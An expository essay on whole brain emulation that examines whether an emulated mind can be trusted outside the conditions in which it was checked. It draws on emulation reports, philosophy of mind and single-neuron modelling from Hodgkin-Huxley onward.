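# Justifying confidence in emulations of human minds outside their observed range

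## What an emulation is and what lies outside its observed range

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan the structure of a particular brain in fine detail, build a model of its working parts from the scan, and run that model on a computer, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original. These parts are mainly neurons, the cells that carry the brain's electrical signals, and synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Complete connectomes exist for a roundworm and the fruit fly. No one has emulated a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, and the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, judged in May 2026 that doing so was probably still a few decades away.

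If anyone did build such a model, they could compare it with the original only under conditions in which someone had observed the original. Those conditions (the inputs, internal states and stretches of time) make up the model's observed range. Many proposed uses fall outside that range. A doctor would want to know how a patient will respond to a drug the patient has never taken. A person who hoped to go on living as software would rely on the model for centuries, longer than any biological brain has lived. Using a model under conditions in which nobody has checked it is extrapolation, and the grounds for trusting it there depend a good deal on the kind of model.

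### Matching the output and matching the cause

"Emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by reproducing that machine's low-level functions. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report that later work still takes as its starting point, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of description.

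They also give a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, meaning everything in it that affects what happens next. An input I arrives, an update rule f fixes the next state, and a rule g turns the state into an output O, such as speech or movement:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The computer model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if F = f as well, allowing for a relabelling that pairs each state of one system with exactly one state of the other. This condition rules out a model whose dynamics are wrong but whose output rule G happens to compensate for the error.

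As a toy case, suppose the real system is a counter that adds each input to a running total and displays the total. A rival model does the same, except that its total never goes above 1,000. The two displays agree on every trial that ends below 1,000, so a tester who has only those trials cannot tell the machines apart. A single very large input would make them diverge. So would a long enough series of ones, even though each input is familiar and only the internal state is new.

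If F = f, the two agree on every input and state, tried or untried, which is why emulation is attractive as a basis for extrapolation. But nobody observes this equality directly. Testers observe inputs, outputs and, with brain recordings, some fraction of the state, and they have to infer the rest.

Exact equality is too strict a standard for a brain, whose activity is noisy and probably chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done.

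*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and illustrates it with a large language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce the author's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. A true emulation would retrieve the memory from the trace that the event left in the brain, or report that there was none. They differ because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so a great many brain states are compatible with the same text.

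This is a good example, but we know in advance which model has the memory trace. A listener who knew nothing of the author's childhood would hear two fluent answers, both in character, and could not tell which was invented. We need evidence other than the answer to show that a model has the trace.

### How much of the brain goes into the model

"The same internal causes" only has meaning at a given level of detail. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces what its memory holds and how its processor works, but not the electronics underneath. For brains, Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from whole functional modules (level 1) down to quantum interactions (level 11). A level 4 model tracks individual neurons, their firing and the changing state of their synapses. Level 5 adds electrophysiology (the ion channels in each cell's membrane, with their currents and voltages). Level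 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites, and more detailed levels add proteins and single molecules.

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to their report, most participants thought a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suspected that elements of levels 8 and 9 would be necessary, at least at first. The idea that any such level is enough is an assumption known as scale separation.

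A model's level limits its range before any testing begins. A level 4 model might reproduce a healthy brain's activity very well yet contain no ion channels for a drug to block. The modeller could add the drug's effect by hand, as a change in firing, but the prediction would then come from the modeller rather than the model.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several dimensions, including the accuracy of the connectome, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types and the capacity of connections to change. They use the term "minimal brain emulation" for a model with enough of these properties to count as an emulation. They measure faithfulness separately, by how closely a model's predictions match a biological reference, so a model can count as an emulation and still predict poorly.

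Sandberg and Bostrom rank their criteria for success in levels. The lowest are a parts list (1a), which is an inventory of the brain's components with their properties and interactions, and a complete scan (1b). Together these yield a brain database (2). None of these three can be run. A functional brain emulation (3) runs and shows a substantial range of basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness. A species-generic emulation (4) has the full human range of behaviour and learning but doesn't reproduce any particular person. An individual brain emulation (5) shows activity characteristic of one person's brain and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. The highest levels are filling a particular social role (6a), having the same kind of conscious experience (6b) and being a continuation of the original person (6c). Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set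 these aside because they are poorly understood and hard to turn into tests.

Rung 5 requires the emulation to be more like the original brain than any other brain is. This is a sensible way to identify whose emulation it is, but a weak guarantee of how the emulation will behave in new conditions. An emulation could meet this standard and still go badly wrong the first time it experienced bereavement or the effects of morphine.

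The 2025 report's scale is more demanding here. For behaviour, its second-highest step is "full in-distribution behavior", meaning that the model does everything right under conditions like those in the data used to build it. The top step, which the report calls complete representation, covers out-of-distribution behaviour and learning over years. An emulation must therefore extrapolate successfully to count as complete, and no amount of testing inside the observed range could show that it does.

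### Verification, calibration and validation

Engineers who depend on computer models distinguish between verification, validation and calibration. *Credibility, Replicability, and Reproducibility in Simulation for Biomedicine and Clinical Applications* (Mulugeta, Drach and colleagues, 2018) describes all three for models of the brain. Verification checks that the program computes its equations correctly. A program that solves its neuron equations in time steps that are too coarse fails this check. Validation checks how well the equations represent the real system for a given use. A program may fail validation even if it solves its equations perfectly, because they might leave out a hormone that matters. Calibration adjusts the model's parameters until its output fits measured data. Because calibration is part of building the model, Mulugeta and colleagues want the data for validation kept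 separate from the data for calibration.

No one can verify a program for all possible inputs. Most brain models also lack an exact mathematical solution to check the program against, so modellers have to compare one numerical approximation with another.

Validation is harder still, because recordings from single cells sample only a tiny part of a network's activity. Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues make this point in *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations* (2018), and add that for many models, including any that rely on changing synapses within a network, nobody can measure the phenomenon of interest in living tissue. They conclude that modellers can often do no more with the available data than check for consistency. As a fallback they propose "substantiation", in which the modeller measures how closely two models agree with each other. This evidence is only circumstantial, as they acknowledge,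 because two models with the same mistaken assumption will agree closely.

Mulugeta and colleagues also illustrate the problem of range with two ellipses, one inside the other. The smaller is the validation domain, the conditions in which someone has compared the model with reality. The larger is the application domain, the conditions in which people intend to use the model. They write that a validation holds only in the area of the data behind it. The two domains differ modestly for most engineering models, but the application domain has no obvious limit for an emulated person who is meant to live a life.

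Medical regulation ties credibility to use for much the same reason. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) pairs a model's credibility, meaning the trust in its predictions that all the available evidence supports, with its "context of use", meaning the model's role in answering a particular question. Under this approach, a brain model might be credible for planning epilepsy surgery but have no credibility for predicting how the patient will vote.

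### Ways of leaving the observed range

The update rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) gives a way of sorting the departures, because they enter it at different places.

New stimuli, such as a face the person has never seen or a question no one has asked them, change the input I. This is the mildest departure from the observed range and the easiest to study, since experimenters can record a brain's responses to some stimuli, leave those recordings out of the fitting, and check whether the model predicts them.

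New bodily or chemical states (fever, anaesthesia, a drug, pregnancy) alter the internal state x, and may do so through variables the model lacks. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues note that models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole populations of neurons respond.

Damage changes the rule f itself. After a stroke or an operation, the original has lost some of its parts, and the modeller has to delete the corresponding parts from the model and hope the rest behaves like the surviving tissue. Good predictions for the intact brain do not establish that it will, because data from the intact brain may not show what the remaining parts do on their own.

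Longer durations let small differences accumulate, as in the counter fed with ones, and they also give the brain time to learn and age. In every organism that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed, the available recordings are at least two to three orders of magnitude shorter than the lifespan. One set of worm recordings ran for 16 minutes per animal, in a species that lives about two weeks. Human data will remain limited too. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each, which is less than six days.

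Some modellers deal with duration by never letting the model run for long without new data. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, a summary of a 2026 review, defines a digital twin brain as a model of one individual that is continually updated with new measurements from the living brain. An emulation whose original has died gets no such updates, so its rules for learning and ageing have to be accurate without correction.

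A task can be new even when every stimulus in it is familiar. Someone who takes charge of a hospital reads ordinary sentences and talks to ordinary people, but the sequence, the stakes and the length of the effort are unlike anything they have experienced before. A tester would have to compare whole courses of conduct, which are much harder to score than a neuron's response to a picture.

Changes to the emulation itself are the strangest departures from the observed range. An operator could run it at a hundred times normal speed, copy it, restore it from a backup, give it a different body or edit its memories. These changes alter F or X directly. Most of them could not happen to the original, so for those there is no f to compare with, even in principle.

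Most real uses will combine several of these. An emulated person who works for thirty years will keep meeting new stimuli and tasks, and will probably have been upgraded a few times.

### What the emulation does and what the person would do

It is easy to confuse the question of whether an emulation does what the person would do in a new condition with the question of what the person would do. The first is about fidelity, which is a relation between a model and a brain. The second is about the person, and people wondered about it long before computers, since few of us can say with much confidence how we would behave in, for example, a siege.

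The emulation of a cautious woman might accept at once if offered the chance to make ten copies of itself. Her friends might conclude that the emulation is faulty, and they may be right. But if they never saw her offered anything like this, they do not know whether she would have accepted too, so the behaviour alone cannot show whether the emulation is faulty. They could also make the opposite mistake of trusting an emulation because it still sounds like her. A model trained on her diary might sound like her whatever happens, and it could be wrong for that very reason if the real woman would have changed.

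Given independent grounds for believing that F = f, running the emulation would show what she would do, and a surprising result would be a discovery about her. Without such grounds, the run shows neither what she would do nor whether F = f. Sometimes people can find out later by observing her when she meets the condition, although a single mismatch proves little, since a noisy brain might have responded differently on another day. No one can ever observe her being copied or sped up a hundredfold, and in those cases "what she would do" needs an interpretation before anyone can try to determine it. It could mean what her brain would do if a surgeon could alter it in the corresponding way.

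How much this matters depends on who is using the emulation. *From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins* (2026) reports that clinicians increasingly use models of individual brains to predict the effects of interventions. Mulugeta and colleagues expect such models to become necessary as treatment is tailored to individual patients, for whom no comparison group exists. But the problem is relatively small for doctors, because they often need to predict the effect of only one departure from the observed range at a time, such as a drug or an operation, and they see the result afterwards.

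Anyone relying on an emulated person's judgement would need much more, including employers and developers who hoped to make AI systems safer by basing them on human minds. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, one of the 2025 report's co-authors gives that hope as his first reason for studying emulation, but adds that he is now less certain of it. Good judgement matters most in situations without precedent, where the record of the person's past conduct is least useful for checking the emulation.

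People who meant to live as emulations would need the most from the emulation, for the longest time, with the least chance to correct errors later. Mapping a brain synapse by synapse currently requires fixing and slicing it after death, so every measurement of the living original would have to come before the scan.

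## The argument from correct parts and correct wiring

Nobody can test a finished emulation in every condition it will meet, but its builders would know how they had put it together, and that is a reason to trust it. If each model neuron responds as the real neuron does, and the connections are the same, then the whole should do what the brain would do, even in conditions the brain has never met. Engineers call this correctness by construction, meaning that they infer a whole is right from how they built it, without relying on tests of the whole.

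### Five premises

Spelled out for a brain, the argument has five premises.

1. The scan captured the brain's complete state, meaning everything about its parts at that moment that affects what they do next.
2. The component models are right. A component model is the mathematical description of one part, such as a neuron or synapse, and it has to give the correct response to every local input that the part will meet.
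3. The emulation includes every interaction among the parts, and between the parts and the body.
4. The chosen level of detail is closed. Nothing at a finer scale changes what happens at this level, except in ways the component models already allow for.
5. The program computes the model correctly.

The conclusion is that the emulation does what the brain would do, including in conditions in which nobody has observed the brain.

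The reasoning works one moment at a time. Write the next state of part i as

s_i(t+1) = f_i(s_i(t), u_i(t))

where u_i(t) is everything that reaches the part from its neighbours and from outside. If all the parts are in the right state now, the wiring delivers the right input to each of them, and the component models put each of them in the right state at the next step. The scan put them in the right state at the start, so they stay right. For noisy parts, the same reasoning applies to the probabilities of the states.

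Sandberg and Bostrom list several of these premises among the assumptions of brain emulation. They assume that researchers can understand the parts at the lowest emulated level well enough to simulate them accurately, and that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some of the body. They also assume that any uncomputable brain activity makes no difference to behaviour. They adopt a proposal by the computer scientist Nick Szabo that designers of an untested technology should name its untested assumptions and the experiments that would check them. The argument from correct parts suits this standard well, because experimenters can investigate most of its premises separately, long before a whole emulation exists.

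### A new whole made of familiar parts

An electronic adder shows why the argument is attractive. Engineers can connect 64 identical units in a row to make a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers. Each unit adds one pair of binary digits and a carry from the unit before it. These three inputs are each 0 or 1, so eight tests cover every case for one unit, and 512 tests do the same for all 64 units. The complete circuit accepts 2^128 pairs of numbers, about 3.4 × 10^38, which is far too many to test. But if the units and wiring are correct, nobody needs to test them all, because an untried sum is only a new combination of cases that testers have already checked in every unit.

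A brain might similarly leave its observed range while its parts stay within theirs. Suppose a woman hears for the first time that her brother has been lying to her about money. Her brain as a whole has never been in this situation, but the news arrives in ordinary words, the neurons of her auditory cortex fire at ordinary rates, and perhaps no single cell in her brain receives an input unlike those it receives every day. A statistical model of her conduct lacks this advantage, because its only observed range is that of her recorded conduct.

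The "perhaps" matters because a neuron is much harder to test than a unit of an adder. Cortical neurons typically have thousands of synapses. With just 1,000 synapses, each either active or silent in a given few milliseconds, there are 2^1000 possible input patterns, and a neuron may never receive exactly the same one twice. A "familiar" input therefore has to mean one that resembles the tested inputs in the respects to which the neuron is sensitive, and we need a theory of the neuron to know which respects those are. Such a theory would be easy to state if neurons simply added up their inputs. But the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2024), in *The Brain Abstracted*, points out that the dendrites of cortical neurons, the branches that receive most of their input, produce electrical spikes of their own, and that researchers have modelled them as miniature neural networks. The argument was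 supposed to solve the problem of untried combinations for the whole brain, but it faces the same problem within each neuron.

A modeller can respond by applying the same argument one level down, treating the neuron as an assembly of membrane patches and ion channels. A channel responds to only a few quantities, such as the voltage across the membrane and the concentration of one or two chemicals, and experimenters can vary these fairly thoroughly across their ranges. This is a reason to prefer a finer-grained model for extrapolation even when a coarser one fits the recordings equally well. But the finer-grained model has many more parts, with more parameters to measure in the particular brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that the abundance of free parameters is already a problem for detailed models.

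An emulation's operators could also log the local conditions of every component, which is impossible in a living brain, and raise an alarm whenever one left its tested range. If the other premises hold, the run is correct up to the first alarm, so the log is accurate until then. But the log can only cover variables that the model contains. The argument suits the woman's conversation itself, but not necessarily the weeks that follow. She may lose three nights' sleep over the news and have high stress hormones for weeks, and by then her neurons would no longer be in everyday conditions.

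### Fever, seizures and new drugs

A fever shifts the balance of currents in every neuron at once, because heat changes how fast ion channels open and close, and does so by different factors for different channels. If a patient has a temperature of 40°C, none of her neurons is operating under its usual conditions, even if she is lying in her own bedroom and hearing nothing new. Similarly, if someone heats the adder chip well past its rated temperature, the 512 tests no longer guarantee even the most familiar sum.

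During a seizure, the brain's own activity pushes it out of its normal range. Large populations of neurons fire together, and potassium can build up in the fluid around them faster than the tissue clears it, which makes the neurons even more excitable. Holding the surrounding potassium constant in a model is a reasonable simplification for ordinary waking life but a bad one for a seizure. Such a model also omits the effect that neurons with no shared synapse then have on each other through the fluid between them.

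A model with ion channels can represent a new drug that blocks some of them by reducing the current through those channels, but only if the modellers know which channels the drug blocks and how strongly. The model can't predict whether a new molecule will bind to a given receptor, because that depends on the shapes of both, which a model at this level doesn't include. Running it would therefore not reveal an effect on a receptor that the modellers hadn't considered.

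Experimenters can test the component models under conditions the original person never experienced, for example by warming slices of tissue to 40°C, bathing them in extra potassium or applying a drug to cells in a dish. If the models pass, the argument supports confidence in the emulation over that wider range. This is one of the argument's better points, but it is only a partial remedy. The cells usually come from an animal or another person and may differ from the original person's, and experimenters test only the conditions they think of.

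### Proofs about software

Correctness by construction is most rigorous in software, where a mathematical proof can sometimes cover every input to a program. seL4 is a kernel, the core program of an operating system, which controls what other programs may do with the machine. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of its code match a formal specification, a precise mathematical description of what the kernel should do. The proof covers even inputs that nobody has tried, but it relies on stated assumptions, which at first included the correctness of the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler that translates the program for the machine.

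A brain has no specification. The developers of an emulation could use the model's equations as one, and a proof like seL4's might then complete the verification. They would still have to validate the equations, because the equations come from measurements and no proof can show that they describe the brain.

Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that neuroscientists only have to discover the specification. Engineers invented digital computers to carry out formal systems, which are rules for handling symbols that stay the same whatever the symbols are made of. A description of a computer can therefore be complete without mentioning its hardware. Nobody designed the brain to carry out a formal system. Neuroscientists arrive at computational descriptions of it by leaving out details, so they have no guarantee that the brain follows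 the rules in those descriptions.

### Scale separation and its limits

The premise that the chosen level is closed depends on scale separation, which holds when one can predict events at a larger scale without tracking the details of a smaller one. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field at the small scale and patterns of light called modes grow and decay at the large scale. A modeller can simulate the modes accurately without following the atoms. Computers are another example, since one can predict what a program will do from its logic operations without knowing the electric currents that carry them out.

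Their counterexample is turbulence, in which swirls of every size affect one another. They write that large-scale prediction is then impossible without simulating everything at the small scale. This is a little too strong, because engineers do predict averages, such as the drag on a wing, using equations that approximate the combined effect of the small swirls. But engineers tune the constants in these equations to experiments, and the equations are most reliable for flows like those in the experiments, so they are not much help with extrapolation.

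Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as an open question whether the brain has a suitable cut-off. They suggest that a simplified account of how a synapse affects signals and changes in strength might replace its detailed chemistry, or that concentrations might replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that small columns of cortex could replace individual neurons. They say whole brain emulation would be infeasible if there were no cut-off. They also cite evidence that stimulating individual neurons can influence sensory decisions. This shows how small a disturbance can change behaviour, though it is not an objection to a model that includes every neuron.

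Scale separation can also hold in a system under some conditions and fail under others. Water moving slowly through a pipe flows smoothly, and a simple formula gives the flow rate, but at higher speeds the flow becomes turbulent. Engineers design computers to keep currents and logic separate, but even this separation can fail. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could read the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that electric charge leaked in neighbouring rows and changed data the program had never accessed. Almost nothing in the behaviour of ordinary programs had suggested this could happen. A brain might likewise be closed at the level of neurons and synapses during quiet wakefulness but not during a seizure, so the evidence for scale separation also has a limited observed range.

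### Building without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom consider it an important hypothesis that nobody needs to understand the whole brain to emulate it. Builders would need a database of its low-level parts and the local rules for how those parts change from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom's example is coherent oscillations, in which many neurons fire in rhythm. These rhythms might bind the features of a concept together. If they arise from the properties of neurons and networks, a complete and correct simulation of those properties will produce them, even if the builders have never heard of them.

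The opposing view is that builders would have to reverse-engineer the brain, working out what its circuits do and how. A small circuit that controls breastfeeding illustrates the difficulty. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire in synchronised bursts every few minutes, and each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes the milk flow. This pattern is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the individual cells, even though the cells were unusually accessible and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain. In their 2008 model, the dendrites release chemicals that spread through the tissue instead of crossing a synapse, whereas in the standard account dendrites only receive signals. A builder using the standard account could have had every connection right and still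 got no bursts.

Learned taste aversion raises a different problem. Animals that become nauseous a few hours after eating a new food learn to avoid it, but they don't if the nausea comes within minutes or after several days. Two molecular processes in the insular cortex seem to be part of the explanation. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste, and one fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that only the last few seconds mattered might be unable to make sense of recordings from these neurons, but might still get an excellent fit if the session were short enough.

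In the thalamus, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through a dendrite. Many receptors start chains of chemical reactions inside the cell that can alter almost anything about it, over almost any length of time. If such oddities are common, there may be nearly as many kinds of part to characterise as kinds of circuit to understand, and ignoring function would then save little of the work it was supposed to save.

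None of this refutes the argument from correct parts. If the model neurons had been right, the bursts would have appeared whether or not anyone understood them. But it is hard to find out that a part is wrong, and on this point the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation requires some functional understanding, because researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant and some knowledge of higher-level behaviour to test their simulations.

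If builders notice that the whole emulation behaves wrongly, adjust a part until the whole behaves properly, and repeat this a few hundred times, the emulation will match the brain in all those conditions. But they have calibrated it to match, so the match is no longer independent evidence that the parts are right. Their confidence now rests on fit, although they may still describe it as confidence in the construction. This is a problem for extrapolation, because in a condition nobody has observed, they would have no wrong behaviour to notice. Functional understanding helps here, because someone who knows what a mechanism does can ask beforehand which of the omitted details it depends on.

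### How much lies beyond the connectome

The premise that the scan captures the complete state is weakest when the scan yields only a connectome. Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that a wiring diagram omits much of what determines how people think and feel. It leaves out neuromodulators, such as serotonin and dopamine, which can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts or silence an entire circuit. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, neuromodulators act on every neuron and every synapse. A wiring diagram also leaves out hormones produced outside the brain, by the adrenal glands and sex organs.

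His clearest evidence comes from drugs. They can make people sleepy, calm or excited, or cause them to hallucinate, and they act so fast that the wiring probably hasn't changed. A person could therefore behave very differently before and after an injection while having the same connectome. A model containing only the connectome could not represent or predict that difference.

This is a strong case against emulation from the connectome alone, but Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed that. Their level 5 models already include states of modulation, and the more detailed levels add more of the chemistry. Mandelbaum anticipates a reply of this sort and calls it subneural functionalism, the view that the properties that matter for the mind lie below the level of whole neurons. He objects that it removes much of the appeal of emulation, because the further down those properties lie, the more researchers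 have to know and record. If they had to copy the brain molecule for molecule, he thinks the project would be entirely unfeasible, even in the medium to long term.

There are many levels of detail between neurons and molecules, however. A record of the concentrations of several hundred substances in every small region of a brain would be enormous, but tiny compared with a record of every molecule's position. The evidence from drugs and hormones shows that some of the chemistry matters, but not how detailed a record of it would need to be.

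Mandelbaum also doubts that copying the wiring would copy consciousness, and suggests that an upload without feelings might have no motives and therefore do nothing, which would be a large failure of prediction. But if the parts respond as the originals would, the emulation will act as the original would have, whatever it feels or doesn't feel. His worry applies to emulations whose parts are wrong, or to a world in which feelings affect behaviour by some route that no model of the parts could include.

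### Replacing a neuron

The most optimistic version of the premise about component models comes from the philosophy of consciousness. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a perfect upload in which a computational element duplicates the input and output behaviour of each neuron. Other elements do the same for non-neural and subneural parts, to the extent that these are relevant. He also describes a gradual version, in which a tiny device attaches to a neuron, learns to simulate it, and replaces it once the simulation is good enough. Further devices replace the other neurons one at a time until none of the originals remains. If every replacement is perfect, the person behaves throughout exactly as she would have without the replacements.

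Chalmers asks whether the result would be conscious, and he openly assumes that such a system is possible. He notes that this assumption would fail if neurons did something that no computer could calculate. The assumption is reasonable for his purposes, but it includes most of what the builder of an emulation would have to show. If a device learns by watching a neuron for a month, its observed range is limited to the conditions of that month. If the patient had no fever in that time, the device has learned little about how the neuron behaves at 40°C, and a replacement that made no difference when it was installed could make a large one during a later fever.

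Chirimuuta argues that the electronic substitutes Chalmers describes fall well short of a neuron's perfect input-output equivalent. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a paper on brain-inspired computer chips, quotes her reply that such an equivalent "would have to be something more like a duplicate". Much of what neurons receive and send is chemical. A single synapse contains 2,000 to 3,000 kinds of protein, according to *The Brain Abstracted*, and each neuron has a set of chemical sensors whose responses depend on the shapes of particular molecules. A part that reproduces only a neuron's response to electrical signals therefore leaves out some of its inputs and outputs.

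An example in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* shows how the difference between a simulation and a duplicate affects extrapolation. A simple computer model of a forest fire divides the ground into squares and applies a rule that any tree next to a burning one catches fire at the next step. A board of upright matches, placed close enough to light each other, follows the same pattern by actually burning, so the paper classes it as a duplicate relative to that model. If it rains, the matches go out even if nobody had considered rain, while the simulated fire continues until someone adds a rule for it. A duplicate can therefore respond in ways that nobody has studied, as a real neuron does when exposed to a new drug. However, the matches are a duplicate only in the respects that the original model picked out, and it would be unwise to use them to predict how a wet forest burns.

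A computer model could in principle include rain, or the shape of every receptor, but Chirimuuta objects in the 2026 paper that nobody could feasibly run it. She calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that people can feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material and that accounts for all the functional capacities researchers have established by observation. Present-day artificial neural networks are feasible to implement but don't account for all of these capacities. A description that included the brain's molecular signalling might account for them, but simulations of biochemistry are too demanding to scale up even to the circuit behind a single cognitive task.

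She expects this to remain so because of how brains evolved. A raised arm, for example, can serve as a signal. If only "up" and "down" count, it carries one bit. If the angle also counts, it carries much more, but the code then depends on having something that bends like an arm. Brains evolved under severe energy limits, and she argues that this led them to exploit as many physical properties of their material as possible. Functions that depend on so many properties would take a great deal of resources to reproduce in silicon.

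The philosopher Zoe Drayson objects that this misunderstands the claim that computation is independent of its medium. She allows that the properties of neural tissue affect how the brain processes information, but argues that a computation is the implementation of a formal system, and a formal system can in principle run on anything. Chirimuuta replies that the existence of computational models is no evidence that the brain implements a formal system, and that even if it does, being able in principle to run that system on other hardware is of little use when the hardware would take up a continent.

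Her argument from thrift has a weakness. Brains also have to be robust. They keep working while their proteins wear out and are replaced, their temperature drifts over the day, and some of their cells die. A model can presumably leave out any variation that a brain tolerates. But natural selection produced this tolerance under conditions that our ancestors met fairly often. Those included mild fevers but no synthetic anaesthetics, so the case for leaving out the detail is weaker for a new drug than for a small change in temperature.

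Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists have not settled how much detail they can omit. She cites 2018 work by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues, in which an extremely simplified model of cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to emulate a brain without modelling every detail. It is weaker evidence that a simplified model would remain accurate under new conditions, since a drug might act on something that only the detailed model contains. Her own standard has a similar limit, since it requires a description to account only for capacities that researchers have already observed. She acknowledges that new observations can always overturn a claim to have met this standard.

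## Single neurons tested outside the conditions used to fit them

Of the five premises, the one about component models is the easiest to test. Experimenters can keep a single nerve cell working outside the body for hours, fit a model to its responses to one kind of input, and then give both a different kind. They have done this since the early 1950s. The models often predict the new responses well, but how well depends heavily on which inputs the modellers used for fitting.

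### The nerve impulse

Neurons send signals as impulses, or spikes, which are brief swings of about 100 millivolts in the voltage across the cell membrane that travel along a fibre called the axon. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, studied them in the squid giant axon, which is about half a millimetre wide and can hold an electrode along its length.

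During an impulse, the voltage changes the flow of ions through the membrane and the flow of ions changes the voltage, so it is hard to tell what causes what. Hodgkin and Huxley broke this loop with a technique called the voltage clamp. They moved the membrane suddenly to a chosen voltage, held it there and recorded the current. At a fixed voltage, no current goes into charging the membrane, so all of it consists of ions crossing. They also made recordings with choline in place of the sodium in the surrounding sea water, which let them separate the sodium current from the potassium current. They then described the total current I through a patch of membrane as

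I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + g_l (V − V_l)

V is the membrane's departure from its resting voltage. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, whose capacity is C. The other three are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak of chloride and other ions. Each g is a constant that sets how easily the ions can cross, and V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which each current stops. The quantities n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the maximum flow is possible at a given moment. Each follows a rule of the same form, for example

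dn/dt = α_n (1 − n) − β_n n

where the rates α_n and β_n depend only on the present voltage. When the voltage jumps, m rises quickly, while h falls and n rises more slowly. Sodium therefore rushes in and stops, and potassium flows out after it.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose all these constants to fit the clamp records, then used the equations to calculate how the membrane would behave without the clamp. For a travelling impulse, they had to guess a speed and solve the equations step by step. Only the correct speed brought the calculated voltage back to rest; with any other, it diverged towards plus or minus infinity. They calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second, about 11% below the 21.2 metres per second they measured in the same fibre. The calculation used that fibre's radius, internal resistance and membrane capacity, but they adjusted nothing to fit the impulse.

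The equations also gave roughly the right shape for the impulse, the right recovery time before the axon could fire again, and a threshold of about 6 millivolts, where experiments gave about 8. The argument from correct parts works here because the behaviour of the whole axon was new but the local conditions of its membrane were familiar. No clamp record contains an impulse, but the clamp had moved the membrane by 6 to 109 millivolts, which covers nearly all the voltages an impulse passes through.

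The speed calculation also involved a change of temperature. The equations describe an axon at 6.3°C, and the fibre was at 18.5°C. Hodgkin and Huxley tripled the rates for every 10 degrees of warming, a factor they took from earlier measurements, and the calculated impulse became shorter by about as much as the real one. But the measured threshold was about 15 millivolts in an experiment at 23°C, whereas they expected the calculated value to stay close to 6. That fibre had been in storage for five hours, so the higher temperature may not explain the difference.

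They wrote that equations of a very different form could probably have fitted the clamp records and predicted the impulse equally well, so the success of their own equations was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. They had already had to give up an earlier theory, in which a charged carrier molecule took sodium across the membrane. That theory gave reasonable values for the current 0.2 milliseconds after a voltage step, but it also required a large current in the opposite direction just beforehand, and there was no sign of one in the clamp records.

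### Fitting to one current and predicting another

A neuron in the cortex has more kinds of ion channel than a squid axon. The number of each kind varies from cell to cell, and experimenters can't measure it directly. Modellers usually inject current into the cell body, record the voltage, and adjust the channel densities in the model until its voltage matches the recording.

Druckmann, Berger and colleagues (2011), in *Effective Stimuli for Constructing Reliable Neuron Models*, asked which injected currents can be used to fit models that also predict responses to other currents. They recorded from five neurons in slices of rodent cortex, using three kinds of current. A step switches on suddenly and stays constant for two seconds, a ramp rises steadily over two seconds, and a noise current fluctuates rapidly, much as the combined input from many synapses might. Each model had eight kinds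 of channel and eleven adjustable parameters. A search program produced 3,000 candidate models for each fit, and the researchers kept those that came within two standard deviations of the neuron's average on every feature they measured, such as spike height.

For one rat neuron, the surviving models gave these results on each kind of current. Errors are in units of the neuron's variability between repeats, and lower is better. Timing scores measure how many of the model's spikes coincide with the neuron's, and 1 is the best score.

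| Current used for fitting | Error on steps | Error on ramps | Timing on noise 1 | Timing on noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.74 | 1.30 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Ramps | 2.38 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Steps and ramps | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Noise 1 | 2.58 | 2.92 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Noise 2 | 2.81 | 2.63 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

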